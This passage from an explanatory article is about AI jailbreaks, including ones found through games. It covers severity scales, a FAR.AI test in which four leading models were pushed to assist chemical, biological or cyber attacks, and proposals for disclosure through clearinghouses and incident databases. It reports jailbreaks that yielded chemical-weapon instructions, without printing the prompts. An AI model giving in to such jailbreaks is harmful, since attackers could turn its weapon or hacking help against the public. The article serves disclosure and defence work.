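However, the scale covers only hacking. Anthropic's accompanying list of what its hacking classifiers should block excludes fraud, cryptocurrency theft and cheating in games, though other classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A trick like the one that won Freysa's prize fund could therefore be worth a lot of money to a thief and still fall outside the scale. The four questions also don't cover how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, which is the first thing a bank would want to know if it learned of a jailbreak from a game.

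The idea is spreading beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS.

The US government had an August 2026 deadline to create benchmarks for the security risks of new models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but was not releasing it publicly. There may be good security reasons for keeping some of it secret, but companies and their customers still can't predict which jailbreak will lead to another suspension.

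A common test would also help governments decide which model to worry about. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an attempt to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The attempt failed on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but succeeded on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. FAR.AI published the results in late July, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they don't show how Fable would have done in June. But they suggest that one narrow jailbreak is a poor reason to single out a model, since others may have much larger weaknesses that nobody has reported to the government.

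### Reporting flaws before anyone gets hurt

American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. NASA does not regulate airlines, so people can report a mistake without telling the agency that might punish them. That agency generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

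A harmless jailbreak in a game is like a near miss in aviation, and a similar reporting system could give studios the protection that Anthropic lacked. But players attempt jailbreaks constantly and on purpose, whereas near-collisions are rare and unwanted. Studios would have to report techniques, because a separate report for each attempt would make the useful ones hard to find. Players also lack a pilot's motive for reporting, especially when a trick earns them rewards.

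Researchers who find jailbreaks usually want companies to fix them, but many have nowhere to report them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and xAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where such programmes existed. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks related to weapons, but the researchers must sign agreements that can stop them from ever discussing what they found.

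Those secrecy agreements can also stop a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company from warning others whose models it works on. This is a serious fault, because jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are the most important ones to share. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 avoids it. Anyone can submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement and can also tell other affected companies, although Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports.

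Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every leading developer to accept reports year-round and publish its standard for judging them. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, warn all affected companies and the government at once, and allow publication after a fixed period. They take the idea for the clearinghouse from CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say the Frontier Model Forum, the Center for a New American Security and the biosecurity group SecureBio have made overlapping proposals.

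Researchers would also need legal protection, because testing a model for harmful answers usually breaks its maker's terms of use, and companies' promises not to pursue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks. Companies may find it safer not to reply to a written report, since it could help someone who later sues prove that the company knew about the danger. If a law protected researchers without addressing this risk to companies, many reports might go unanswered.

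Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because they need long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies instead on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The experience with DAN supports Google's argument, since it showed that blocking one prompt achieves little if people can reword it. But a company can't begin long-term work on a weakness it hasn't heard about, and a feedback button is a poor way to hear about one if it lets users mark an answer as unsafe but gives them no space to describe the method.

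Keeping a jailbreak secret is easier to defend while it still works, because criminals could use it before the company fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to secrecy that continues after the fix.

These measures were not designed for players. The proposed clearinghouse would check the identity of everyone who submits a report, and a player who has made a game character say something rude is unlikely to go through that. The player may not even know which company's model the game uses. The studio does know, so it is more realistic to expect the studio to report.

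Public incident databases require nothing from studios or players because they can work from news reports. The OECD runs one that separates incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm could occur. A harmless jailbreak fits well in the second category. The European Commission wants its own incident reporting to be consistent with the OECD's work, so regulators may come to rely on this distinction. An AI currently sorts the entries and can make mistakes, as it did with the BioShocking demonstration. A database built on news reports will also miss tricks that journalists don't write about, probably including most of those that players find.
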